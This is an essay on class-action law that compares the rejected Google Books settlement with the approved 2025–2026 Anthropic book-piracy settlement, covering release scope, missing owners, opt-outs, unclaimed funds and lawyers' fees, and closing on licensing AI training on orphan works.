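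Owners who could not be found would have kept one real protection. If they turned up later, they could tell Google to stop selling their books and collect any money the Registry still held for them. An owner who found out in the eighth year might have lost very little. But these rights would have been useless to an owner who never learned that her book was on sale. Grimmelmann (2011), in *The Elephantine Google Books Settlement*, reports that by the opt-out deadline owners had claimed only about a million of some twelve million scanned books. Some of the unclaimed books were out of copyright, but millions were still in copyright.

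He also describes a problem with representing the missing owners in court. A class representative is supposed to be a typical member of the class, but any owner who comes to court to speak for the missing owners is no longer one of them.

### An advantage no rival could buy

The settlement left owners free to license their books to Google's competitors as well. But to sell *Dust and Snow*, Amazon would have had to find the daughters and get their agreement. If a book's owner was impossible to find, Amazon could not have sold it lawfully. Only Google could have offered libraries a collection that included these orphan books.

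The Justice Department asked the parties to consider extending the licences to other companies, and they declined. A rival could in theory have done what Google did by scanning millions of books, waiting for a lawsuit, and settling on the same terms, but Grimmelmann thought this highly unlikely. The rival would have faced the same procedural obstacles, a judge might have suspected the lawsuit was collusive, and the authors and publishers who had settled with Google would have had reason to oppose similar deals for its competitors.

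Some of the people most worried about the deal would not have been legally bound by it. Libraries feared that Google could charge whatever it liked for a subscription they could not do without. The settlement excluded pictures, yet photographers' groups objected both to the exclusion and to the terms. They expected the settlement to bind them in practice by fixing the terms on which anyone would later license their work.

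Supporters replied that many of these books had no seller, so a single seller would be an improvement. Grimmelmann suggested that one seller might be worse than either none or many, because it would give one company so much power. That is hard to accept for a reader who wants one particular book, since an expensive copy is better than no copy. His argument is stronger for the wider market, because control of the orphan books could have strengthened Google's lead in online search and raised the price of a subscription that every university would feel it had to buy.

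### What Judge Chin decided

Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement on March 22, 2011. He had received about 500 submissions, and the vast majority opposed it. About 6,800 class members had opted out, which Chin called an extremely high number, but they were a small share of the class. They would be less than 2 percent of a class of 500,000, and the plaintiffs thought this class might number in the millions. In *Shutts*, about a tenth of the class opted out. The opt-outs are good evidence of what writers who followed the case thought, but weak evidence of the views of those who had never heard of it.

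Chin found that most of the usual considerations favoured approval. Experienced lawyers had negotiated at arm's length, the authors might well have lost at trial, and the settlement amount was reasonable. He also rejected the complaints about notice, because the plaintiffs had sent more than 1.26 million individual notices in 36 languages and newspapers had covered the case heavily.

The judge ruled mainly that the forward-looking part of the deal went beyond what a court may approve under Rule 23. Under the law he applied, a class settlement may release claims that nobody raised in the lawsuit, but only if they arise from the same facts. The authors had sued over a search tool that displayed snippets. The settlement would have let Google sell entire books, which it had not been doing, and Google's lawyer said at the hearing that it would not have tried to defend selling them without permission.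 The Justice Department thought the court could approve a settlement of the claims over past scanning. The later Anthropic book settlement stayed within that limit by releasing only claims over past conduct.

The plaintiffs argued, reasonably, that every class action has members who never appear and that courts routinely bind them. Chin replied that such people usually give up only a claim for damages over something that has already happened. The missing book owners would have given Google a licence to use their property in the future by saying nothing.

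It is less clear how far Judge Chin ruled on adequate representation. He first wrote only that there was a "substantial question" about whether the named plaintiffs' interests conflicted with those of other class members. Eight pages later, he said that they had not adequately represented some of the class. Grimmelmann's *Inside Judge Chin's Opinion*, a post on his blog The Laboratorium, treats the future releases as the only ground Chin thought sufficient by itself to reject the settlement. That may be right, but the later passage reads like a finding.

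Chin had three groups in mind. Academic authors mostly want people to read their work, and many of them would have preferred orphan books to be free for anyone to use, while the Authors Guild and the publishers wanted revenue. Foreign owners had trouble finding out whether they were in the class. The Copyright Office's online directory left out works registered before 1978, and until recently a foreign owner had to search the records in Washington in person or pay $330 for a staff member to do it. The missing owners had the most direct conflict with the parties who negotiated the settlement, because every owner who failed to opt out gave Google another book to sell.

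Chin was also troubled that the settlement would release people's copyrights without their consent. The Copyright Act says that no government body or "other official or organization" may seize an author's rights, but he did not decide whether the settlement broke that rule. He left open whether it violated international treaties, though he thought it significant that France and Germany had objected. He wrote that the settlement would give Google a de facto monopoly over unclaimed books, but he did not find a breach of antitrust law. He thought the concerns about readers' privacy were real but not enough reason to reject the settlement.

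The judge thought the deal went too far for a class action, partly because he believed Congress was better placed than "private, self-interested parties" to decide who should look after orphan books and on what terms. But he did not hold that a court may never approve a settlement that affects such books.

The Laboratorium also points out a tension in what Chin wrote about notice. He found it hard to imagine that many class members were unaware of the lawsuit, yet he later wrote that many authors would "simply not know to come forward". Both could be true, since even good notice misses some people. But *Mullane* tolerated such gaps because all the beneficiaries shared the same interest. The owners who registered their books with Google had different interests from those who never appeared, so that reasoning does not excuse the gaps here.

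Chin urged the parties to try an opt-in settlement, in which Google could sell a book only if its owner agreed. This would have answered most of the objections, but it would also have prevented Google from selling any orphan books, because missing owners could not opt in, just as they could not opt out. Google could already make deals with owners it could find.

### Future claims and future conduct

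The asbestos settlements released the claims of people who would fall ill later because of what the companies had already done. The Google Books settlement also released claims over things Google had not yet done. Grimmelmann explains the difference with an invented company, Warhol Soup, which sells a bad batch of tomato soup:

- People who have already fallen ill accept $50 each and give up their claims. This is an ordinary settlement.
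- People who fall ill later from the same batch must also accept $50. This releases future claims over past conduct.
- People who fall ill from any batch the company ever makes must accept $50. This is a future-conduct release.

Even someone who is healthy today should worry about the third settlement, because it gives the company less reason to keep its kitchens clean. The next batch might cause botulism, for which $50 would be absurd compensation. Unlike a settlement over past conduct, which can pay people too little for a harm but can't cause it, a settlement that permits future conduct can make new harms more likely.

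Grimmelmann objects first that nobody has the information to judge such a deal. Google was to set the price of many books with an algorithm it had not yet written. The subscription was supposed to earn market rates for the owners and give the public broad access, although a higher price would help the owners and reduce access. The judge had to decide whether the deal was fair to owners without knowing what their books would sell for.

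The soup company's weaker incentive to be careful is an example of moral hazard, in which people take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. Grimmelmann also imagines that the oil company BP caused a small spill some years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and settled with everyone in the Gulf states by setting up a single $1 billion fund for all its future spills. The claims programme for the real disaster paid out more than $2 billion, though a $1 billion fund might have looked generous at the time of the settlement. BP would have saved nothing by preventing the accident, because it had already paid its fixed sum.

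His third objection is that such releases concentrate power. When millions of people each own the rights to a book or two, no single company can control the market for old books. A class action can give one defendant all those rights at once. This may affect people outside the class, such as libraries and rival booksellers, who have no say in the settlement and no legal claims to bargain with.

He also thinks that judges are badly placed to plan an industry. The parties write the agreement in private, and the judge can accept or reject it but not rewrite it. Much of what the judge knows comes from people who want the agreement approved. A legislature can hear from everyone affected and amend a bill clause by clause, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the result. Grimmelmann describes a lawsuit against health insurers that ends in a settlement with new rules for the whole health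 system. Most people would see that a judge should not do this, and he thinks the universal bookshop differed only in degree.

He would allow future-conduct releases, but he proposes that judges examine them more closely than other settlements and apply a rule he calls parity of preclusion, under which a class may give up in a settlement only what it could have lost at trial. If Google had won its case, it would have been free to go on scanning books and showing snippets, so a settlement could allow it to do so in exchange for payment. But no verdict about snippets could have given Google the right to sell *Dust and Snow*, so no settlement of that lawsuit could either.

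Grimmelmann therefore disagrees with part of Chin's opinion. Chin complained that the settlement would reward Google for copying books without permission, but Grimmelmann thinks the problem was that Google had taken too little risk. If Google had sold whole books and waited for the owners to sue, the owners would have had a very strong case, and that threat would have improved their bargaining position. The settlement would instead have given Google the right to sell books without ever having to defend doing so.

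### The case for the deal

The settlement's supporters made a serious argument that millions of books would stay out of reach without it. The National Federation of the Blind told the court that about thirty million Americans cannot read print because of a disability, and that the deal would give them unprecedented access to information. Students at small colleges could have searched and read much of what was on the shelves at Michigan or Stanford. Owners of forgotten books would have earned something from them again, and the money held at the Registry would have given missing owners a reason to come forward.

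Congress was not about to solve the problem either. It had considered orphan works bills in 2006 and 2008 and passed neither. Even those bills would have required a diligent search for each book's owner, which would have been hopeless for a project of this size. And copyright law already makes some exceptions to the rule that users must ask permission first. American law permits certain nonprofit performances unless the copyright owner objects, and in many countries royalty-collecting societies represent owners who have not opted out.

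For many missing owners, the supporters were probably right. If someone sells a forgotten novel, the novelist's heirs lose nothing they were using, and they receive 63 percent of the revenue if they turn up. But some owners care about more than money. A 79-year-old nature writer told the court that people might use her books to vilify the animals she had spent her life defending. An English author did not want anyone to digitise his work. These two had heard about the settlement and could object. Some of the missing owners must have similar objections, but nobody can tell which ones.

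Public access is a good reason to let people use orphan books, but it applies equally to a university, a charity or a rival company. It does not justify giving only Google, the company the Authors Guild had sued, the right to sell them.

### The freelancers' settlement

On August 17, 2011, five months after Chin's ruling, a federal appeals court seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about future use. The case arose from a dispute between freelance writers and newspaper and magazine publishers. The publishers had licensed articles to electronic databases such as LexisNexis, often when their contracts with the writers did not mention electronic rights. After an appeals court ruled for six freelancers, other writers brought class actions in 2000. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling for the six in 2001 by seven votes to two.

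In 2005 the publishers and databases agreed to pay between $10 million and $18 million. Writers who had registered an article with the Copyright Office could get $150 for it, and in some cases $1,500 or more, while payments for unregistered articles started at $5. The databases could keep selling the articles unless the writer refused, but a writer who refused would receive 35 percent less. As with Google Books, anyone who did nothing granted a licence for future use. Michael Boni represented the authors in both cases.

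The Second Circuit's *In Re Literary Works in Electronic Databases* (2011) relied on *Amchem* and *Ortiz* to reject a settlement because the named plaintiffs had not adequately represented everyone in the class. Writers with only unregistered articles had an obvious reason to want their own representative, since the payment scale heavily disadvantaged them. But the court saw nothing improper in releasing claims over future use. It reasoned that the writers had asked for an order against future sales, so a trial would have decided whether those sales could continue.

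The next day, Grimmelmann argued in *A Brief Note on Future Infringement*, a post on The Laboratorium, that both rulings were right. The freelancers had sued because the databases had been selling their whole articles for years. If the publishers had won at trial, they could have gone on selling the articles, so the settlement gave them nothing they could not have won in court. Google had never sold the authors' books, and no result in a lawsuit over snippets could have allowed it to start.

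The freelance objectors' lawyer replied beneath the post that he agreed, but still did not see how a court could grant rights in people's work without their explicit consent. He added that the appeals court had not discussed the point. He was right that parity of preclusion leaves this question open. A freelance writer who had never heard of the case would have licensed her articles by saying nothing, just as the daughters would have licensed the memoir. The rule limits how much a silent person can lose, but she still needs someone loyal to bargain for her. This is why the freelancers' settlement could satisfy parity of preclusion and still fail the test of loyal representation.

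Grimmelmann thought the appeals court's ruling had also ended any hope of reviving the Google deal, because book owners were at least as divided. In a mock obituary, The Laboratorium's *Google Books Settlement, 2008-2011* (2011), he wrote that the settlement was "survived by millions of orphan works".

### What the missing owners got

The parties never brought Chin an opt-in version of the settlement, and the authors resumed their suit over scanning and snippets. In 2012 Chin certified a class and found that some of the same plaintiffs could represent it. Grimmelmann saw no contradiction, because people may be fit to defend others' existing rights without being fit to negotiate a publishing deal for them. The appeals court set aside the certification on July 1, 2013, in *Authors Guild v. Google*, and told Chin to consider fair use first.

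Google had scanned more than twenty million books when Chin ruled in its favour that November. The appeals court agreed with him in 2015. The authors' lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in *Authors Guild v. Google* (Smith, Harrison and Gaber, 2015), and it declined in 2016.

No certified class existed when Google won, so the judgment bound only the authors who had sued. Missing owners kept their legal claims, but claims over scanning and snippets have little chance of succeeding, because another court in New York would follow the same precedent. The missing owners are therefore bound in practice by a case in which nobody represented them. They never received the $60 a book, and nobody built the Registry that was supposed to look for them.

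The public got some of the benefits without the settlement. The Authors Guild had also sued several of Google's partner libraries, which shared their scans through a digital library called HathiTrust. The Second Circuit (2014) held that fair use allowed the libraries to offer full-text search and to give people with print disabilities access to the books.

The same lawsuit showed how unreliable the label "orphan" can be. In 2011 four of the libraries planned to let their patrons read books whose owners they had failed to find. The first list included a book by Walter Lippmann, one of the best-known American journalists of the twentieth century. Authors quickly found serious mistakes, and the libraries suspended the plan before releasing any books, so the courts never decided whether it was legal. As for *Dust and Snow*, Google may scan it and show a few lines without paying the family, but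 it would need the daughters' permission to sell a copy.

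## The Anthropic book settlement

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, downloaded about seven million book files from two pirate websites, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It kept them in a central library and copied some to train language models. In August 2024 three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company for copyright infringement. They settled for $1.5 billion, more than any earlier copyright class action had produced. The settlement avoids the main fault of the Google Books deal, but it still takes claims away from the owners of tens of thousands of books who may get nothing in return.

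### From the fair use ruling to final approval

Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025 and summarized his rulings that October in *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He held that it was fair use to train language models on the three writers' books, and to scan printed books Anthropic had bought in order to save space and make them searchable. Downloading millions of pirated books to build a library was not fair use, at least on the evidence he had seen. Only Anthropic had asked for a ruling before trial, so Alsup had resolved every disputed fact in the writers' favour, which a jury might not have done.

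In July he allowed the writers to represent other owners whose books Anthropic had taken from the two sites. Claims Journal's *Judge Allows US Authors Suing Anthropic to Band Together* (2025) reports Anthropic's complaint that nobody could prove copyright ownership "millions of times over in a single lawsuit". Anthropic had good reason to worry, because a jury can award between $200 and $150,000 for each infringed work. For the 482,460 books the settlement eventually covered, the total could have been anything from $96 million to $72 billion. With a trial due in December, the two sides agreed terms on August 25.

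Alsup refused to approve the agreement at the first hearing, on September 8, because the lawyers had only a draft list of books and had not yet written a claim form or a plan for dividing the money between co-owners. He gave preliminary approval on September 25, after they answered a long series of written questions. He also went through the notice to class members line by line. He made the lawyers remove a "guarantee" of payment and a request not to contact the court, and ordered them to give opting out equal standing with filing a claim.

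That last order mattered because class counsel had a reason to prefer that owners file claims rather than withdraw. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* let Anthropic cancel the deal if owners withdrew more than a certain number of books (the number is redacted in the public copy). Class counsel would then have lost their fee.

The administrator posted the notices on December 1, 2025. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín then took over the case, held the fairness hearing in May 2026, and approved the settlement on July 20.

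### The Works List

A book had to meet three conditions to qualify:

- It was among the LibGen or PiLiMi files that Anthropic downloaded.
- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identification numbers that publishers and Amazon give to books.
- Its owner had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

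The registration dates matter because American law generally lets an owner claim statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work only if she registered in time. It also presumes that a registration made within five years of publication is valid. The conditions therefore gave everyone in the class the same remedy and much the same evidence.

The lawyers' experts matched Anthropic's files against copyright and publishing records to produce the Works List, and only owners of listed books are bound. If a book meets all three conditions but the experts missed it, its owner is outside the class and keeps her claim. Alsup insisted on this because the administrator also used the list to find people to notify. Without this rule, the owner of an unlisted book might have lost her claim even though no one had tried to write to her. In return, Anthropic agreed not to dispute that the listed books qualify,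 so owners had to prove only that they owned them.

An author could type a title into a website to find out whether they were in the class. This was a great improvement on the Google Books settlement, where many foreign copyright owners could not tell whether they were.

In the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Martínez-Olguín found that the administrator had delivered notice for 99.5 percent of the listed works. A book counted as reached if at least one notice for it did not come back from the post office or email system, even if its publisher got the letter and its author did not. The administrator wrote to 594,945 potential class members, and the notices to about 89,000 of them, or 15 percent, came back.

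### A release of past copying only

Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, uploading, scanning, storing and use of the listed books, including for training. They kept any claims over what Anthropic did after August 25, 2025, and over its models' outputs from any date. The agreement also rules out treating the release as a licence.

Suppose a novelist never hears of the settlement, and in 2027 Claude reproduces a chapter of her book for a user. She can still sue over the chapter, or if Anthropic downloads a new pirated copy. Under the Google deal, a copyright owner who never heard of it would have licensed Google to sell her out-of-print book until the copyright expired.

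The release also passes Grimmelmann's test of parity of preclusion. If a jury had found the downloading to be fair use, the class would have lost these same claims over past copying. No verdict in this case could have decided whether Claude may reproduce a chapter, because the lawsuit was about what Anthropic put into its models, not what came out of them. One objector complained that the release was too narrow, and Martínez-Olguín replied, correctly, that a narrow release is good for the class.

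But owners who dislike AI training did not gain much. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them, but it may keep its scans of printed books. It also stated in the agreement that none of the pirated files were in the training data of any model it had released commercially. An owner can still sue over later training, but she might well lose, given Alsup's fair use ruling. A settlement that also licensed later training would remove that risk for Anthropic, but it would release claims over future conduct, the problem that defeated Google's settlement.

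### Where the unclaimed money goes

The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 works, before costs. Alsup compared this with $750, the legal minimum for ordinary infringement and the most common award in copyright cases. By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent. That left about 42,000 works unclaimed, worth $130 million at $3,100 each.

The administrator shares any unclaimed money among the owners who did claim, and none of it goes back to Anthropic. A charity receives only what would cost too much to distribute. After court-approved fees and expenses, about $1.378 billion remains. If the owners of every listed book had claimed, the payment would have been about $2,855 per book. Divided among only the books claimed by April, it is about $3,127. The unclaimed shares therefore add about $270 to the payment for each claimed book, leaving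 aside interest and any later claims.

The first version of the Google settlement had a similar fault. Alsup dealt with part of the problem in the Anthropic settlement. Anyone who claims a book has to name its other owners if she can readily do so, and the administrator then writes to them. If their right to a share is established, the administrator sends them a cheque even if they never file a claim, so an author who forgets to file should still be paid if her publisher claims the book and names her.

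But if nobody claims a book, its owners lose both their legal claim and their money. This is harsher than the Google deal, which would have kept a missing owner's earnings for up to ten years in case she turned up. The Anthropic settlement would have given the three daughters who inherited *Dust and Snow* better protection against future use of the book, but only a few months to collect their money.

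A deadline makes practical sense because the owners of most of the 42,000 books may never be found and the other authors want to be paid. Still, the court could have held a tenth of the unclaimed money in reserve for five years, which would have covered late claims on about 4,200 books.

### The owners left out

Most of the books that Anthropic took are not on the settlement's Works List. The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* explains why. About three million of the seven million files were duplicates. Of the four million different works, around 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and most of those had no American registration. Many of the 1.5 million English works were also unregistered or were registered too late. Other files were empty or damaged. The Works List covers only about 12 percent of the four million works.

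Many of the people outside the class objected, including federal employees, authors who had never registered their books, and Italian publishers such as Garzanti and Longanesi. Martínez-Olguín struck their objections because only class members have standing to object to a class settlement. She added that they had lost nothing, since the settlement left their claims intact. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* notes that the most substantial objections came from these outsiders.

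The judge was right that excluding people is fairer than binding them without paying them. The Kansas court in *Shutts* also excluded gas owners whose notices were returned undelivered. Exclusion lets people keep their claims, but that is only a partial answer if the claims are too small to pursue. Someone who registers a book only after the infringement began usually cannot get the fixed damages or have the defendant pay her lawyer. She has to prove her actual loss, which for one pirated copy might be little more than the price of the book. A novelist in Milan may therefore have a claim worth $20 while a registered author has one worth $3,100, even though Anthropic downloaded both books from the same website.

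Class actions exist mainly to let people bring claims that are too small for a lawyer to take individually, such as a claim for $20. Yet this class left out owners of unregistered copyrights, the people who could least afford to sue alone. A separate class for them would be hard to organise, because each owner's loss may be different and many of the books come from countries with different ownership rules. The owners are also running out of time, because copyright claims expire after three years. Some of the evidence will be lost once Anthropic destroys its pirated files, unless a court or another law requires it to keep them.

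### Trying to leave

By the February 9, 2026 deadline, 350 people and companies had validly opted out. They withdrew 1,802 works, or 0.37 percent of the list. Each had to send an individual signed request, because the agreement did not allow anyone to opt out a whole group.

An owner who opts out of the settlement also removes her co-owners. If either a novelist or her publisher opts out, neither gets any money from the settlement for that book. This avoids settling one owner's claim while the other's goes to court, but someone who wanted the money can lose it through another person's decision. The administrator had to tell the other owners about the opt-out, and they could then ask the owner who left to rejoin before a second deadline.

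Martínez-Olguín also ruled on ten late requests and accepted two. Esquivel, a writer in Mexico, learned of the settlement from a friend on February 10, the day after the deadline. She told her nephew and co-author, Castells, who said he had never received a notice. They spoke to a lawyer two days later. Castells sent his request on February 16, and Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke, sent hers on March 30. She said that she could not understand the English notice and that nobody had provided a Spanish one. The notice did include a line in Spanish with a telephone number for a translation, but that doesn't help someone who never reads that far.

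The judge refused to let Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, opt out late. The administrator had mailed notices to his correct address in December, March and April, and none was returned. Passman had asked his publisher about the settlement on April 17 but did not try to opt out until June 30. He is a less sympathetic case than Esquivel, since he is a lawyer and waited more than two months. However, the only notice the judge found he had certainly received was dated April 29, eleven weeks after the deadline. For the earlier notices, she relied on the administrator having mailed them.

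Owners who opted out on time kept the right to sue, but that right may not be worth much. About a third of them had joined lawsuits by July 2026 (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*). The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They had help from ClaimsHero, a firm that had recruited authors by advertising much larger payouts. The court had made ClaimsHero change its advertising because it did not make clear that signing up could mean leaving the settlement. In June 2026 another judge held that the authors could not sue all the companies together (Daily Journal's *Authors must pursue AI copyright claims separately, judge rules* (2026)). Carreyrou's group and Anthropic have agreed to try private mediation by June 14, 2027 (PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026)).

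Anthropic argues that those who left the settlement sued too late. It first made this argument against Carreyrou's group in February 2026. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit* (2026), the company relied on the group's own complaint, which pointed to a December 2021 paper in which Anthropic had disclosed using a pirated dataset called Books3. The group sued four years after that paper.

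The argument came up again in a larger case, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, brought by 102 authors, estates and publishers. Anthropic stopped downloading from LibGen in July 2021 and downloaded the PiLiMi files in August 2022. If the three-year limit runs from the copying, the LibGen claims expired in July 2024, just before Bartz sued, when the PiLiMi claims had about a year left. A class action normally pauses the time limit for the people it covers, so the PiLiMi claims could still be in time. The LibGen claims could be too, because many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the copying, or should have.

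PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) summarises the company's answers. Anthropic says a single sentence about late discovery is not enough to cover 875 works. It also argues that the *Bartz* lawsuit did not pause the time limit for claims about uploading books to other people or keeping a central library, because the *Bartz* complaint had not raised them. And it says eight of the works are missing from the approved list of opt-outs, so the settlement still binds their owners.

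Anthropic's point about uploading is hard to reconcile with the settlement, because the release specifically covers uploading. Owners who stayed in the class gave up that claim. If Anthropic is right, the lawsuit ended their uploading claims without preserving those of owners who left. The notice had described opting out as "the only option that allows you to bring your own separate lawsuit". That would still be true, but an author might reasonably have expected such a lawsuit to have a chance of succeeding.

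The court had not ruled on the time limit by October 10. On October 19, Judge Pitts gave the two sides until June 30, 2027, to gather evidence, and he will not set a trial date before a conference in March 2028 (PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026)).

Leaving the settlement can still be worth the risk. Suppose an author owns all the rights to her book, expects a jury to award $15,000, and would owe her lawyer 40 percent. She would keep $9,000 if she won, so she needs roughly a one-in-three chance of winning to match the $3,100 she would give up by leaving. If she expects only the usual $750, she would do better to stay.

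### What silence proves

Martínez-Olguín called the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable", pointing to the high rate of claims and the small number of people who opted out. Research on other class actions suggests that so high a claims rate is unusual, but that few people opt out of most settlements.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) used records from seven large claims administrators on 149 consumer settlements. In the median case that required a claim, 9 percent of the people who received notice filed one. The average, with larger cases given more weight, was 4 percent. In a typical settlement of this kind, more than nine people in ten do nothing even when filing a claim would get them money, so it would be odd to read their silence as approval.

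Owners of 91.3 percent of the Anthropic works filed claims, but that figure is not directly comparable to the FTC's because the court counted books and the FTC counted people. One publisher can claim thousands of books, and one co-owner's claim is enough for the whole book. People also have more reason to file for $3,100 than for a $10 refund. The Anthropic figure shows that, for most of the books, someone connected with the book heard about the settlement and wanted the money. It doesn't show that they thought the price was fair, because an author who stayed in the class would do better to claim than to get nothing, even if they thought the price was far too low.

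For *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller collected published court opinions from 1993 to 2003 that reported how many class members opted out or objected. On average, less than 1 percent opted out and about 1 percent objected. In consumer cases, less than 0.2 percent opted out. Cases with published opinions are not a random sample, and judges may be more likely to mention unusual numbers. But if nearly everyone stays in nearly every settlement, good or bad, the 0.37 percent opt-out rate in the Anthropic case is very little evidence of whether this one was good.

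The share is even smaller if one counts people, since the 350 who opted out are about 0.07 percent of the 506,194 whose notices did not come back. Google Books is a more useful comparison because both classes consisted of authors and publishers. About 6,800 people opted out of that settlement, almost twenty times as many, although its class was also several times larger. This is some evidence that authors who were paying attention preferred the Anthropic deal.

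None of this evidence concerns the owners of the 42,000 unclaimed works. Some may have read the notice and ignored it, while others may be dead or not know they own anything. Whether the settlement treated them fairly depends on the people who negotiated it and the judges who checked it.

### Tests of loyalty

All three class representatives were authors or authors' companies. No publisher served, although authors and publishers had to split most of the payments. The Supreme Court had rejected the *Amchem* settlement over a similar conflict. Alsup thought how they split the money was "mostly collateral" to the claim against Anthropic, and he decided to wait and see whether the lack of a publisher representative caused objections.

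The judge here had a better justification than the judge in *Amchem*, because the asbestos settlement fixed the payments for people who were not yet ill, while this one left owners free to rely on their own contracts. Authors and publishers also had separate lawyers who advised on the claims process. For most books, owners can accept an equal split, which gives the author and publisher about $1,560 each from an award of $3,127. Textbook contracts vary too much for a standard split, so those owners have to state what share they think they are due. If the owners cannot agree, a special master, a private lawyer appointed by the court, decides, and nobody can appeal the decision.

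The complaints came from authors. Two objectors told the court that the process left out authors' agents and that the special master would favour publishers. Martínez-Olguín had checked the special master's record for conflicts and rejected the complaint. PayAuthors reports that in October 2026 the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, an outside group, wrote to her alleging that the dispute process was confusing, full of faults and tilted towards publishers. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, describes a failure that favoured neither side. The administrator listed seven of her books as disputed although she and her publisher had both told it that they agreed.

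One author's case shows how much the split can matter. Daniel Gilbert opted out of the settlement, which cancelled the claim that his publisher, Wiley, had filed for the same book. Under his contract, he keeps everything he wins if Wiley does not pursue an infringement after he asks it to. Writer Beware reports that he asked Wiley to do so, waited the thirty days he had given it, and is now asking a court to confirm that Wiley has no share. Wiley could reply that it pursued the infringement by filing the settlement claim.

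Alsup also looked into side deals. Because one owner can withdraw a whole book, an author could opt out and then ask her publisher for money to come back. The notice therefore bans such payments and warns that the court may refer demands for them to prosecutors. The court also refused to pay law firms it had not appointed, even those that said they had worked for the class. A judge can hold class counsel to a duty of loyalty but has much less control over firms that join through a private arrangement.

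Class counsel fell short in handling some objections. Martínez-Olguín noted that they had known of some objections and chosen not to put them on the record. They then argued that many objections were procedurally improper, but she declined to reject any for that reason. In April 2026 one objector, Lea Victoria Bishop, had to ask the court to unseal her own objection and those of others, though class counsel did not oppose her request (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order* (2026)). Other class members need to be able to read objections to learn of possible problems with the settlement and to write better objections themselves.

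The clearest conflict was over fees, because every dollar for the lawyers came out of the class's fund. Class counsel first asked for $300 million, or 20 percent of the fund, and later reduced this to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín started from the value of their time, which she put at $27.1 million for about 34,000 hours, including work still to come. She multiplied this by 3.75 to reward the lawyers for the result and for the risk of losing, and awarded $101.6 million. Authors Alliance calculates that this is about $2,953 an hour. She also cut the payment to each class representative from $50,000 to $15,000.

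The judge's decision saved the class about $86 million compared with the lawyers' second request, or $195 for each claimed book. Several class members had objected to the fees, but she overruled them, reasoning that she had already reduced the award. Judicial review worked as it should here, though the case also shows that the lawyers could not be left to set their own fees. In their favor, they won an unusually large payment quickly, and paying lawyers by the hour gives them less reason to do that. But a fee of $101.6 million seems unlikely to discourage lawyers from bringing the next case.

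The judge is also holding back 10 percent of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed. The written agreement lets them collect their fee as Anthropic pays into the fund, but Alsup had recorded a promise that they would be paid only as the class was paid. The promised arrangement is a better test of loyalty because it gives the lawyers a reason to resolve cases like Powers's.

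Two of the firms that the court left out of the fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit (Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). An appeal about fees alone does not delay payments to the class, though an appeal against the settlement itself would have. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, would go out the week of November 23, 2026. Owners whose books were in that round were due to learn their proposed shares on November 13 and had until November 20 to dispute them.

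## Licensing AI training for authors who cannot be asked

The Anthropic settlement paid for past copying and granted no licence. A company that wants to train its next model on the same books has to rely on fair use, get permission from the owners, or leave the books out. If the law requires permission, someone will have to give it on behalf of owners who can't be found. The lawyers in a class action could negotiate a licence covering every class member who doesn't opt out, or a legislature could let an organisation license the works.

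The case for binding missing owners is weaker for AI training than it was for Google's library. A reader who wants one forgotten memoir can't substitute a different book, but a language model trained on a million books would hardly change without it. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that AI companies often pay for specialist collections they cannot easily replace. Leaving out orphan works is therefore a realistic option in English, but a worse one in a language with few books, where orphan works may make up much of what is available.

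### Fair licensing through class actions

Nguyen and Porter, two American law professors, think class action settlements may be the best chance of getting creators paid for AI training. They argue that Congress and regulators are too slow, and that a single illustrator has no bargaining power against a company worth billions. They want courts to reject fair use for training and encourage "fair licensing" instead. Under their proposal, payment would reflect each creator's work, the licence would not cover technologies that do not exist yet, and the company would have to credit the human authors. Creators could join or leave at any time rather than by a single deadline.

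A court could probably approve a licence like this, unlike the Google Books deal. Under Grimmelmann's rule, a class may give up in a settlement only what it could have lost at trial. A company that is sued over training and wins on fair use can go on training, so a settlement could license more training of the same kind. Nguyen and Porter's limit on new technologies would help keep the licence within Grimmelmann's rule.

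The right to leave at any time has limited use. An author who leaves in the third year can keep her book out of the next model, but the company can't easily remove it from the current one without retraining. A missing author won't use the right at all, so credit might do more for her. A chatbot couldn't sensibly name a million authors in every answer, but the company could publish a searchable list of the books it used, where her granddaughter might find the title.

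The proposal would also reach fewer orphan works than one might expect, because it would leave unregistered works unlicensed. One of the two cases Nguyen and Porter use as models is the Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, whose proposed classes include only owners in the United States who registered their copyrights in time. Because of a similar condition, Anthropic's settlement excluded most of the works the company took.

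Nguyen and Porter suggest using statutory damages, which range from $750 to $150,000 per work, as guideposts for prices. Those amounts are partly meant to deter infringement, so they are a poor guide to what a willing buyer would pay. A better comparison is HarperCollins, which reportedly asked its authors to license books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. However, that price was for books whose authors the publisher could ask.

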